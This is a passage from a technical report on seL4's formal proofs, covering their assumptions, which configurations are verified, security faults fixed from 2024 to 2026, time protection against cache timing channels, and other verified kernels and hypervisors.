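The last two assumptions are that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. The Foundation considers both much less likely to cause problems than the assumptions about code and hardware. A separate small program can recheck Isabelle's proofs.

### State missing from the model

The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. The Foundation says this is false because the model leaves out timing, which the next section covers. A model can also leave out stored state, as happened soon after the team finished the information-flow proof.

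Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, describe a channel that the proof did not rule out. Murray's team had warned in its paper that the proof might still hold if the kernel failed to clear some processor register that it never read. Within a month of the team writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel in the exclusive monitor, a small record that ARM processors keep to help programs update shared memory safely. The kernel did not clear this record when it switched threads, so one partition could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The team had imagined the problem arising on some future processor, but Lyons found it on ARMv6, the one for which they had verified the kernel.

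The kernel never used the exclusive monitor, so the kernel model did not include it, and no theorem about that model could reveal the leak. The team then used a detailed model of ARM's instructions to look for other state of this kind. They proved integrity and confidentiality properties for the ARM model and later connected them to the kernel model.

Detailed processor models also have gaps. ARM's manual leaves the results of some instructions unknown, and the real value may change from moment to moment. Khakpour and colleagues proved that ARM's instructions keep programs apart, using a model in which every unknown result is the same fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot thought this was probably harmless for that proof, but a reader would have to study about 7,000 lines of definitions to discover the mismatch.

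### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs?

Each proof applies to a particular combination of processor and kernel options. One option is hypervisor mode, in which the kernel uses special processor features to host virtual machines, each running a complete operating system such as Linux. Another is the mixed-criticality version (MCS), which controls how much processor time each program may use. MCS is designed for systems such as cars, where critical and less critical programs share a processor.

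The table gives the position in late 2026, with dates for the newer results.

| Processor and options | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode or floating point | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | April 2024 | April 2025 | August 2026 | No |
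| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | No | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, standard | June 2020 | Yes | Yes | May 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86, without virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 with virtual machines, or 32-bit x86 | No | No | No | No |
| Multicore, any processor | No | No | No | No |

The table is based on seL4's list of verified configurations, which was out of date for 64-bit Arm and the mixed-criticality version. Proofcraft announced the results from 2024 onwards. Heiser (2021) announced the machine-code result for RISC-V, the first for any 64-bit processor, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

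The 32-bit Arm version of seL4 still has the most complete set of proofs. It is also the only version with a proof that a user-level program sets up the initial capabilities correctly, though Proofcraft has started the same proof for 64-bit Arm. By November 2025, every supported Arm platform had at least one verified configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a verified configuration for only one RISC-V board.

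Changing a configuration option can invalidate a proof, so a product that runs seL4 on a supported board may not be running a verified kernel. The developers designed the proofs to allow some changes, such as a different number of partitions. Most other changes require rerunning the proofs to see whether they still succeed.

The lack of multicore proofs is the biggest gap, since most modern processors have several cores. The existing proofs cover only one core, which avoids the problem of two cores changing the same kernel data. seL4's developers describe its multicore version as generally stable, but it has known open issues. It also does not support the partition scheduler, so they do not expect it to satisfy noninterference.

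Lewis (2024), in *multikernel roadmap*, presented an intermediate goal, the static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of memory. No copy can access another's data, so each resembles the single-core kernel in the existing proofs. Programs on different cores can still share memory that the kernels map but never read or write. In April 2026 Proofcraft reported progress on extending the proofs to this arrangement.

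### The faults fixed since 2024

The seL4 developers publish the security faults they fix, so one can compare those faults with the proofs' assumptions. Seven such faults appear in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Release | Fault | Worst effect | Affects verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|---|
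| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Bad pointer while sending an interrupt to a virtual machine, on multicore Arm | System crash | No |
| 13.0.0 | Cache operation on a page that is not writable, on 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | System crash | No |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written back to main memory, on some Arm platforms | A program sees old contents | Not limited to unverified ones |
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Incorrect records about virtual processors, on x86 | System crash | No |
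| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Cache operation on a page that is no longer mapped, on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | System crash | Yes |
| 16.0.0 | Jump to an address chosen by an attacker, on 64-bit x86 with virtual machines | Attacker's code runs in kernel mode | No |
| 16.0.0 | One register not switched correctly between threads, on Arm in hypervisor mode | A thread reads back the wrong value | Yes |

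The x86 fault in version 16.0.0 was the most dangerous because code in kernel mode can ignore every check. To exploit it, an attacker needed control of both a virtual machine and the program that manages it. The refinement proof rules out this kind of attack on verified C code, but nobody had verified the x86 code for virtual machines. Evidently, the same community using the same design can still write critical bugs into a microkernel without a proof to expose them.

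The cache fault on 32-bit Arm is a more serious problem for the proofs because it was in every earlier release, including the configuration with the fullest set of proofs. The kernel did not check that a page was still mapped before performing a cache operation on it, and the whole system crashed if it was not. The proof could not reveal the missing check because cache operations in the model have no effect on the kernel. Reviewers also missed it, although the Foundation describes this low-level code as thoroughly reviewed by hand.

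A program needed fairly broad authority to trigger the crash. Systems built with Microkit or CAmkES, two frameworks for assembling fixed sets of components, do not give their components the necessary capabilities. But any component with an Untyped capability could create threads that had them, so the danger was greater in systems that let untrusted components manage their own memory.

The register fault affected threads that run with the privileges of a guest operating system. With the right timing, one such thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read back from the register. The developers rated the fault medium severity. Like the exclusive-monitor leak, it occurred because the kernel mishandled processor state when it switched threads. The proofs assume that the kernel switches registers correctly.

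For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and audited code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues and recommended that users upgrade, because some of the changes affect security. The audit concentrated on unproved code, so it provides little new evidence about the code covered by the proofs.

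Work on proofs has also turned up faults. While working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found that the kernel could undo certain changes to a virtual machine's timer registers, a fault Alison Felizzi found independently. The correctness proof for that processor, which Proofcraft had finished a year before the integrity proof, had not exposed the problem. Either the specification contained the same mistake, or the mistake lay in the register handling, which is assumed correct in the proof. The mixed-criticality proofs led to several of the fixes in version 16.0.0.

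### Has a fault ever contradicted a theorem?

The closest cases are the two faults that affected verified configurations in 2026. In one, a cache operation could crash a verified kernel, although the team had proved that every kernel call finishes and that the C code never fails. The other fault, in versions 14.0.0 and 15.0.0, let one thread change another's register value, even after Proofcraft had completed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025. The release notes describe this as a limited compromise of integrity.

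Neither case strictly contradicts a theorem, because the theorems assume correct cache operations and correct register switching, and those assumptions did not hold. The same reasoning covers the memory-clearing fault in version 13.0.0. The developers wrote that it broke functional correctness in the sense that cleared memory might not look clear to a program that bypassed the cache. The proof treats the cache as invisible, so the theorem did not rule this out.

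Murray and van Oorschot point out that this defence would work for any fault. A proof is a deduction about a model, and no observation of a real machine can refute a sound deduction. The absence of a contradiction is therefore weak evidence that seL4 is secure. A more useful question is whether anyone has found a bug in code the proof covers that the model could have represented.

seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since they completed the integrity proof, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every unproved category in verified configurations, including boot code and assumptions about hardware and the compiler. Unverified configurations also had defects, though fewer than ordinary software. The comparison is fair because the verified and unverified parts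 share developers, programming style and tests.

Whether the count is zero depends on how the 32-bit cache fault is classified. The developers attribute it to an assumption, but a critic could attribute it to a kernel call that lacked a check. Even if the fault is counted, the proved code has a far better record than the unproved code. On verified configurations, no fault in the table let a program obtain a capability or mapping it should not have had.

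Tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler, support the same conclusion. Researchers used a tool called Csmith to look for cases in which compilers produce wrong code. They found such cases in every compiler they tested except the version of CompCert under development in early 2011, which they tested for about six CPU-years.

### The contrast with Linux

AI models made it much easier to find operating-system flaws in 2026. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found several flaws in the Linux kernel, which has not been formally verified, and combined them without human guidance to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

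Microsoft's researchers searched Linux with an AI system codenamed MDASH. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, reports the results:

- The team sent 59 bug reports to Linux's developers.
- 33 of the flaws received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- Linux's developers accepted 38 fixes.
- The team demonstrated eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full administrative control, known as root access.

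*Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes a flaw in the code that handles TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. Anthropic exploited the flaw to run commands as root on servers that used an extension of TCP. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and two major versions of Linux did not yet have a fix.

These figures do not show that seL4 is safer line for line. Linux has about 2,000 times as much code, does far more, and gets far more scrutiny. A system built on seL4 would also need networking software, which could contain the same TCP flaw. That software would run outside the kernel, though, so an attacker who took it over would gain only its capabilities. How much harm those capabilities allow depends on the rest of the system.

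The seL4 theorems hold whichever calls an attacker makes, so they remain valid as attackers become more skilful. But they assume that the boot code, cache routines and firmware are correct, and AI models can search that code for faults as readily as they search Linux. Defenders have good reason to search there first.

### What "secure" means in a security proof

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three things people may mean when they call a system secure: that it withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack by someone with specified powers. A security proof establishes only the third, and only for the model, but many readers assume it rules out every possible attack. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

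Specialists can find the theorems difficult too. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

A security proof can fail in practice because somebody deploys the system incorrectly. For example, the information-flow theorem does not apply if a builder leaves device interrupts on. An attacker may also have powers that the model omits, such as a precise clock, or the hardware may not behave as expected, as with Rowhammer. Murray and van Oorschot treat the first case separately because the system's configuration is under its control, while the powers of attackers and the behaviour of memory chips are not. Listing the assumptions about attackers separately makes it easier to notice when somebody has made a proof work by assuming a weaker attacker.

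They also warn that a proof can burden a system without stopping real attacks. Some systems need to keep programs' memory separate but can tolerate leaks through interrupts. Nobody had proved the weaker version of the information-flow theorem that their builders might expect to apply with interrupts on, so the builders would have to give up either interrupts or the theorem. The partition scheduler, which the team added to make the proof possible, may have introduced some timing channels.

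If one of a proof's assumptions fails, the theorem logically guarantees nothing. Murray and van Oorschot expected the proof to keep some practical value, though they knew of no way to measure it. The faults in seL4 suggest that the loss depends heavily on which assumption fails. The faulty register switching exposed the contents of one register, and the cache fault could stop the system but did not give anyone new authority. A malicious device with access to all of memory would remove almost all of the guarantee.

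The seL4 Foundation argues that its assumptions are not weaknesses, because listing them greatly reduces what people have to examine. Klein made the same case in 2009, writing that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation". That leaves about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code to examine, along with the cache routines and the behaviour of the hardware. Every operating system makes assumptions of this kind, even if nobody has written them down.

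The record mostly supports this argument. Before the 2026 crash, the published list already included cache management and the assembly code for entering and leaving the kernel, where registers are at risk. Anyone using it as a guide would have looked in roughly the right places. But even a short list can take a lot of work to check. The hardware assumption covers an entire processor, whose internal design the manufacturer may keep secret, and some assumptions are hidden in the model's definitions. In 2018 Murray and van Oorschot saw little incentive for anyone outside certification laboratories to do this checking. The audit for version 17.0.0 was a substantial attempt at it, at least for the kernel's own code.

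## Can leaks through timing be closed, and can that be proved?

Programs that share no memory can still leak information to each other through timing. seL4's developers have closed every timing leak they measured on one experimental processor, but ordinary Intel and Arm processors lack some of the operations their method needs. The developers have proved that the method works for a general model of an operating system, but they have not finished the proof for seL4 itself.

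### How two isolated programs can communicate

Main memory is much slower than a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches. Each core has small, fast level 1 (L1) caches for data and instructions, backed by larger, slower L2 and L3 caches. A core also has a TLB that caches address translations, branch predictors that predict which instructions will run next, and prefetchers that load data a program seems likely to need. The contents of these parts are the microarchitectural state, which affects how fast a program runs but not the results it computes.

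Suppose a malicious program, the Trojan, knows a secret and wants to send it to a spy in another partition. The two take turns on one core. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe a common technique called prime-and-probe, which could work like this:

1. The spy reads a large buffer of its own, which fills the L1 data cache with the spy's data.
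2. During its turn, the Trojan either reads a lot of its own memory, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache, or does nothing.
3. The spy reads its buffer again and times the reads. Slow reads mean 1 and fast reads mean 0.

The memory management unit allows all of these accesses because each program reads only its own memory. Programs can signal through the TLB and the branch predictors in much the same way.

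A program can also leak secrets by accident. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) reproduced an attack on the encryption program GnuPG. While GnuPG decrypted a file on one core, a spy program on another core monitored a shared cache and detected each use of GnuPG's squaring routine. The time between uses revealed the bits of the secret key.

The seL4 proofs do not cover these leaks because their hardware model follows the instruction-set architecture, the description of a processor on which programmers rely. The architecture specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, which leaves manufacturers free to make processors faster. Heiser, Murray and Klein conclude in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* that this description is enough for correctness but not for security. In the seL4 model, two machines that differ only in their cache contents are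 in the same state.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, made these channels an urgent problem. Nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable (Liang 2025, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*). Both attacks exploit the fact that processors run instructions provisionally, before a branch has been decided or an access check has finished. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, but their effects on the cache remain.

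In Meltdown, a user program tries to read kernel memory. The processor eventually blocks the access, but by then instructions it ran provisionally have used the forbidden value to choose which part of the program's own memory to load. The program then works out the value by timing its accesses to that memory. seL4 relies on the hardware to check memory accesses, and Meltdown showed that such a check can block an access too late to keep the data secret.

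Spectre misleads the branch predictor so that a non-malicious program speculatively runs instructions that expose its own secrets. Such a program can therefore act as a Trojan even though nobody planted one.

Version 9.0.0 of seL4, released in April 2018, includes defences for x86 processors (seL4, 2018). Against Meltdown, the 64-bit version removes most of the kernel from the page tables while user programs run, keeping only the small part needed to enter and leave it. The default defence against Spectre protects the kernel but not user programs from one another. To protect those, builders can turn on options that clear some branch-prediction state at each switch between programs. These defences block particular ways of obtaining a secret but leave open the cache channel through which it can be leaked.

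### Dividing, flushing and waiting

Ge and colleagues tried to close timing channels with a set of operating-system mechanisms they called time protection, which aims to prevent anything one partition does from affecting how fast another runs. The kernel must either divide each piece of microarchitectural state between the partitions or reset it before the next partition runs.

The kernel can divide the outer caches by a technique called colouring. These caches use a physical address to decide where data may go, and system software controls which physical pages each partition receives. Each page can occupy only one region of the cache, known as its colour. The number of colours is:

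colours = S / (w × P)

A cache has S/(wP) colours, where S is the size of the cache, P is the size of a page, and w is the number of places in which the cache can put any given piece of data. The Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested had a 256 KiB L2 cache with w = 8, which gives eight colours with 4 KiB pages. If one partition has pages of four colours and another has the rest, neither can push the other's data out of that cache. The 32 KiB L1 data cache also had w = 8, so it had only one colour and the kernel could not divide it.

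Colouring suits seL4 because programs supply the memory for kernel objects. If the initial thread gives each partition Untyped memory in its own colours, the kernel's records about that partition are in those colours too. But partitions still share the kernel's own code, and Ge and colleagues showed that this could leak information. Their sender made one of three kernel calls or did nothing, and the receiver detected which parts of the cache the kernel had used. This channel carried about 395 bits a second. They closed the channel by giving each partition a separate copy of the kernel in its own colours.

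When a partition's turn ends, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It blocks the old partition's device interrupts, so that a device cannot interrupt the next partition at a moment the old one chose.
2. It switches to the new partition's thread and copy of the kernel.
3. It enables the new partition's interrupts.
4. It flushes the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
5. It loads the few pieces of data that the kernel copies still share, to make later accesses to them equally fast each time.
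6. It waits until a fixed time after the timer interrupt, then starts the new partition.

The wait is necessary because the flush can leak too. The processor has to write any modified data in the L1 cache back to a lower level, so the flush takes longer if the old partition changed more data. On the Arm processor, a Trojan could use this to send about 1.4 bits per switch. The wait hides the difference if the fixed time is at least as long as the slowest possible switch.

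### What the measurements found

Ge and colleagues tested an Intel Core i7-4700 and an Arm Cortex-A9. In each test, a sender transmitted symbols and a receiver measured times. They calculated the mutual information between the two, which is the average number of bits that one measurement reveals about the symbol. For n equally likely symbols x and a measured time y, it is:

M = (1/n) Σₓ ∫ p(y|x) log₂[p(y|x) / p(y)] dy

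If the times follow the same distribution whatever the symbol, M is zero. Even then, a limited sample usually gives a small positive value by chance. To find out how large, they made 100 random shuffles of the times among the symbols, which destroys any real connection, and calculated a 95% limit, M₀. An M above M₀ indicates a leak.

The table gives the leak per symbol in millibits, or thousandths of a bit, with M₀ in brackets.

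| State used to signal | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Predicted branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
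| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Time protection greatly reduced most of the leaks, but the L2 channel on the Intel processor still leaked despite the colouring. Ge and colleagues suspected the data prefetcher, and switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the chance limit of 4.1. The remaining leak through the L1 instruction cache was negligible.

The Arm result for branch targets is weak evidence that the channel was closed. The measured value is below the chance limit, but that limit is about ten times the size of the original leak, so the test could have missed a leak as large as the original. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can never prove that no leak exists, which is a good reason to want a formal proof.

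The protection had little effect on performance. A partition switch took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with 271 microseconds on the Intel processor and 414 on the Arm one if the kernel flushed every cache. A turn usually lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a 30-microsecond switch adds well under 1%. Giving programs only half the colours slowed most benchmarks by less than 2% on Intel and less than 1% on Arm. The worst slowdown on Arm was 6.5%, which fell to 2.5% with three-quarters of the cache. Some programs that shared a core with an attacker ran faster with the protection, because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

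The benchmarks do not include the delays caused by scheduling in fixed turns. Heiser and colleagues note that under such a schedule, a device may wait tens or hundreds of milliseconds for its driver to respond.

### Why ordinary processors fall short

The Intel processor had an instruction to flush all its caches but none to flush only L1, so Ge and colleagues had to imitate one. They read a buffer as large as the L1 data cache and followed a long chain of jumps to fill the instruction cache. This works only if the processor replaces old cache contents in the expected order, and Intel does not document that order. Intel later added a flush for the L1 data cache on some processors, but not for the instruction cache.

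Arm processors could flush their L1 caches, but every processor the group investigated had other state that software could not fully reset, especially in branch predictors and prefetchers. None of the tested platforms had a hardware operation for waiting until a fixed time, although a software loop worked well in the measurements. Heiser and colleagues concluded that nobody could fully implement time protection on the hardware available at the time.

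The cores of a multicore processor also share a connection to memory, so a Trojan on one core can signal to a spy on another by using enough of the connection's capacity to slow the spy down. Colouring and flushing do not prevent this, and Intel's limits on each core's share are only approximate. Heiser and colleagues accepted "(temporary) defeat" on this channel. To exclude it, a system has to use only one core while it handles secrets, or run the same partition on every core at once. Otherwise, its builders have to decide that deliberate leaks between cores do not matter. Time protection also does not cover leaks through heat, power use or sound.

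### New operations for RISC-V

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers can design processors for it and add instructions to them. Nils Wistoff at ETH Zürich and colleagues, including members of the seL4 group, added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. It resets all the microarchitectural state inside the core, then waits until a specified minimum time has passed. Buckley and colleagues report that fence.t increased the core's silicon by 0.4%, took no longer than flushing the L1 data cache, and closed every known timing channel on that processor.

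They ran seL4 on this core, using a reprogrammable chip, and repeated the attack through the kernel's code. The channel carried 9.6 millibits per symbol with a shared kernel and 0.1, the same as the chance limit, with separate copies of the kernel.

The collaboration has also built a last-level cache that software can partition directly. Colouring divides a cache into equal, fixed regions and ties each partition's share of the cache to its share of memory. The new cache allows partitions of different sizes, and the kernel can flush one partition without flushing the others. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison reported in July 2026 that the group's RISC-V platform now had all three operations missing from ordinary hardware: a complete flush inside the core, a wait until a fixed time, and a selective flush of the last-level cache.

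### Proving something about time without predicting it

Nobody can realistically model how long each instruction takes on a modern processor, but Heiser and colleagues argue that a proof does not need such a model. Suppose a step takes time f(m), where m is the microarchitectural state that affects its speed and f can remain unknown. If m is the same whatever secret the Trojan holds, then f(m) is the same too. The proof must then show that no secret reaches the part of m that affects the spy, which existing techniques for storage channels can handle.

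Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, turned this idea into a machine-checked definition and proof in 2023. Their model adds flushable state, partitionable state and a clock to the usual description of an operating system. After each switch, the next partition starts at time:

T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃

T₀ is when the timer interrupt is due, and w₀ is the longest that another interrupt can delay it. The other terms are the longest possible times for flushing the shared parts of the outer cache (w₁), flushing the core (w₂) and doing the rest of the switch (w₃). All five are fixed in advance, so the starting time cannot depend on a secret.

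The team also had to tighten the definition of nonleakage, the secrecy property already proved for seL4. Under the old definition, if the policy lets partition r inform partition v, then v may learn anything that r can observe. Once the model includes caches, that covers too much. Sison and colleagues describe a browser that holds passwords and can reach the network only through a trusted encryption server. The browser could leave a pattern in the caches that affects the server's speed, and the server could unwittingly pass that pattern on to the network. In the notation used earlier for a single step, their condition becomes:

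Same(scheduler, s, t) and Same(v, s, t) and Channel(r, v, s, t) ⟹ Same(v, s′, t′)

Channel(r, v, s, t) means that states s and t agree on the data that r may send to v in that step, such as the contents of a message. Cache contents and timing never count as permitted data.

The proof is about 7,900 lines long. It applies to any operating system that fits the model, but somebody still has to show that a particular kernel fits it.

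### Connecting the proof to seL4

To fit the model, seL4 must not leave one partition's secrets in another's part of the cache when it accesses memory itself. The order of those accesses is impossible to know exactly, because compilers and processors rearrange them. Buckley and colleagues therefore used a touched-address set, TA, which contains every address that the kernel might access during a partition's turn. Their proof allows for any sequence of accesses within the set. The key invariant is that, after translation to physical addresses:

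TA ⊆ memory of the running partition

They proved in Isabelle that if a kernel model satisfies the secrecy property with this set included, maintains the invariant and performs each switch correctly, then no secret reaches the microarchitectural state that another partition can observe. In 2023 they had not yet proved that seL4 meets these conditions.

The formal work exposed a flaw that earlier measurements had missed. Loading shared kernel data before each switch does not put the cache into a known state, because the result depends on the cache's replacement policy. With seL4's partition scheduler, the problem largely disappears. Almost all the shared data can be divided, and the kernel always accesses the rest in the same way, so those accesses reveal no secrets.

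Adding the touched-address set to seL4's specification proved much harder than the team had expected. Many existing proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, but recording each address changes the set. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counted about 685 remaining breakages in the proofs about the abstract specification and an unknown number below that level. The team abandoned the plan and now gives each partition a fixed set of addresses, aiming to prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. Liang developed a way to carry this result down to the C code and demonstrated it on a small part of the kernel.

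| Result | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time protection works in a general operating-system model | Proved in 2023 |
| Any kernel that meets the stated conditions prevents these leaks | Proved in 2023 |
| seL4's abstract specification meets the conditions | In progress |
| seL4's C code meets the conditions | In progress |
| One-way communication without timing leaks | Implementation in progress, proof still to come |

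Even a finished proof will depend on promises from the hardware. The main ones are:

- Software can divide or reset all the state that affects timing.
- The time for each flush has a known upper limit and depends only on the part of the hardware being flushed.
- The delay that an outer cache adds to an access depends only on data competing for the same space.
- Software can wait until an exact time.

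The first promise is the hardest to check. A processor might contain a predictor that its designers forgot to connect to the reset. The theorem would still be true, but the processor would leak, much as ARM's exclusive monitor did after the earlier proof.

### When partitions are allowed to communicate

The proof in progress covers only partitions that never communicate. One-way communication is harder. In the earlier example of two partitions, Partition 2 can only read the page it shares with Partition 1, but reading the page can push parts of it out of the outer cache. Partition 1's own accesses then become slower, which reveals what Partition 2 did, even though information is not allowed to flow from Partition 2 to Partition 1.

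The notification in that example has a similar problem. Buckley and colleagues explain that the time to send a signal can depend on the receiver's state. They expect seL4 to need a separate, slower kind of notification for this purpose.

Varun Sethu tested several solutions for shared memory on seL4 in 2025, and Sison summarises the results. Copying each page between private buffers closed the channel but added 19–34% overhead per page. Reserving colours for shared pages wasted memory and still required a way to reset that part of the cache. Loading other data to push out the old contents did not work reliably. The group is now using the partitionable cache, which can flush the shared region directly, and is adding the necessary wait after each flush.

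### Were the developers wrong in 2013?

When the seL4 team published its information-flow proof in 2013, it argued that nobody could fully exclude timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and could only reduce how much information they leaked, according to each system's risks. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) announced the aim of proving that seL4 eliminates microarchitectural timing channels on hardware that meets a new contract. Murray and Klein were on the 2013 team and later worked on the timing proofs.

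The two positions are compatible. Time protection has not made commodity hardware secure, and measurements of it on Intel and Arm processors largely support the earlier view. The difference is that the developers no longer treat the hardware as fixed. The RISC-V work gives good evidence that a single core can have the necessary operations with little overhead. But that evidence comes from one open-source design, and the proof for seL4 is unfinished. In July 2026 Sison still described modern hardware as largely missing at least some of the required features. On an ordinary processor, the 2013 advice still applies, which is to decide how much leakage the system can tolerate and reduce the channels to that level.

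## Have other kernels and hypervisors been proved to the same standard?

Several teams besides seL4's have produced machine-checked security proofs for working systems. None of these proofs covers as many properties as seL4's, but some go further in other respects, especially for processors with several cores. Many of the systems are hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer and keep them apart.

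### A proof about a model

INTEGRITY-178B is a commercial separation kernel that Green Hills Software sells mainly for aircraft. In 2008 US evaluators certified it at level EAL6+ of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for grading product security. The evidence included a proof, checked by the theorem prover ACL2, that information flows between partitions only where the policy allows. The property resembles the single-step condition used for seL4. It requires that, after each step, the new contents of any part of the state depend only on parts that are allowed to influence it.

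The INTEGRITY-178B theorem is about a handwritten model of the kernel. Reviewers compared the model with the C code piece by piece and argued informally that the two match. The seL4 team found 144 bugs, mostly simple slips, while linking its specification to its C code, which gives some idea of what such a review has to catch. The reviewers may have found every such slip in INTEGRITY-178B, but no machine checked that they did.

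### Three proofs that reach the code

In 2016, David Costanzo, Zhong Shao and Ronghui Gu published an end-to-end security proof for a simple version of CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University. They showed in the proof assistant Coq that processes cannot learn each other's data, and they carried the result through a verified compiler to a model of x86 assembly. The seL4 team used several separate tools for this step. The proof covered a version of CertiKOS which ran on one core and whose processes did not exchange messages.

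Komodo (2017) protects enclaves, which are programs whose data must stay secret even from the operating system. Its developers wrote the small monitor that guards the enclaves in Arm assembly, so they did not have to trust a compiler. They proved that the monitor is correct and that an untrusted operating system can neither read nor influence an enclave's private data except through a few permitted channels. Komodo also runs on one core.

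Nickel (2018), developed by Nelson, Bornholt and others, is a verification framework that uses an SMT solver to look for covert channels in the design of a kernel's system calls, then checks the code. Sequential process numbers are a typical covert channel. If a kernel numbers new processes in order, a program can create two at different times and work out from the gap between their numbers how many processes other programs started in between. The team used Nickel to build NiStar, a small single-core kernel, and proved noninterference for both its interface and its implementation.

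### Several cores at once

A second version of CertiKOS, also from 2016, has a correctness proof for several cores running kernel code at the same time. seL4 still has no such proof. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) put the effort for the CertiKOS proof at three person-years for 6,500 lines of code. They also describe a danger that the proof does not cover.

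Suppose a hypervisor must give a virtual machine access to physical page *p*, which is free. Page *p* + 1 holds another machine's secrets. A faulty function locks the page table, writes *p* + 1 into it by mistake, immediately replaces that with *p*, and releases the lock. The table is correct before and after, so the function passes if a proof compares only those two states. But the lock doesn't stop the memory management unit from using the table while the wrong entry is there. If the same virtual machine is also running on a second core, it can read page *p* + 1 before the correction, even though the hardware checks every access.

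Li and colleagues closed this gap by requiring the specification to record every write that another core might notice. They applied the method to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which by their count has more than two million lines of code. Verifying all of it was out of the question, so they split it in two:

- KCore, with 3,800 lines, runs at a higher privilege level and controls all access to the virtual machines' memory and registers.
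- KServ contains everything else, including the Linux kernel, and the proof treats it as hostile.

The Coq proofs for SeKVM show that KCore's code matches its specification, and that neither KServ nor another virtual machine can read or alter a virtual machine's private data. The proofs took two person-years. SeKVM keeps most of KVM's features and uses an IOMMU to guard against malicious devices.

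Strict noninterference would forbid a virtual machine from sending even encrypted data through KServ, since the encrypted data depend on the secret. The proof therefore replaces such data with a number that does not depend on any other machine's state. This allows ordinary input and output, but the theorem then assumes that the encryption is strong.

Li and colleagues found most of their bugs during the noninterference proofs, after the code had matched its specification. The seL4 team found its faulty read-only capabilities in a similar way. Later in 2021 the SeKVM team extended its hardware model to include TLBs and caches, which the seL4 proofs assume behave correctly.

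### Kernels written in Rust

*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a microkernel written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The kernel has 6,000 lines of executable code, and the team proved it correct with Verus, a tool that turns Rust code and its specification into formulas for an SMT solver. Verification took about 1.5 person-years, and a modern laptop can recheck the whole proof in under 20 seconds.

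| System | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|
| seL4 | 20 |
| CertiKOS | 14.9 |
| SeKVM | 6.9 |
| Atmosphere | 3.3 |
| VeriSMo | 2 |

These ratios come from Chen and colleagues. VeriSMo, also in Rust, is a security module that protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor beneath it. The figures for the Rust systems are lower partly because of automation, which itself has to be trusted. Anyone relying on Atmosphere has to trust Verus, the solver Z3, the Rust compiler, about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust, and about 700 lines of specification stating facts that Verus lacks and nobody has yet proved.

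Atmosphere runs on several cores, but only one can execute kernel code at a time. Other cores can still read a page table while that core updates it, so Atmosphere's developers, like Li and colleagues, treated each write to the table as a separate step.

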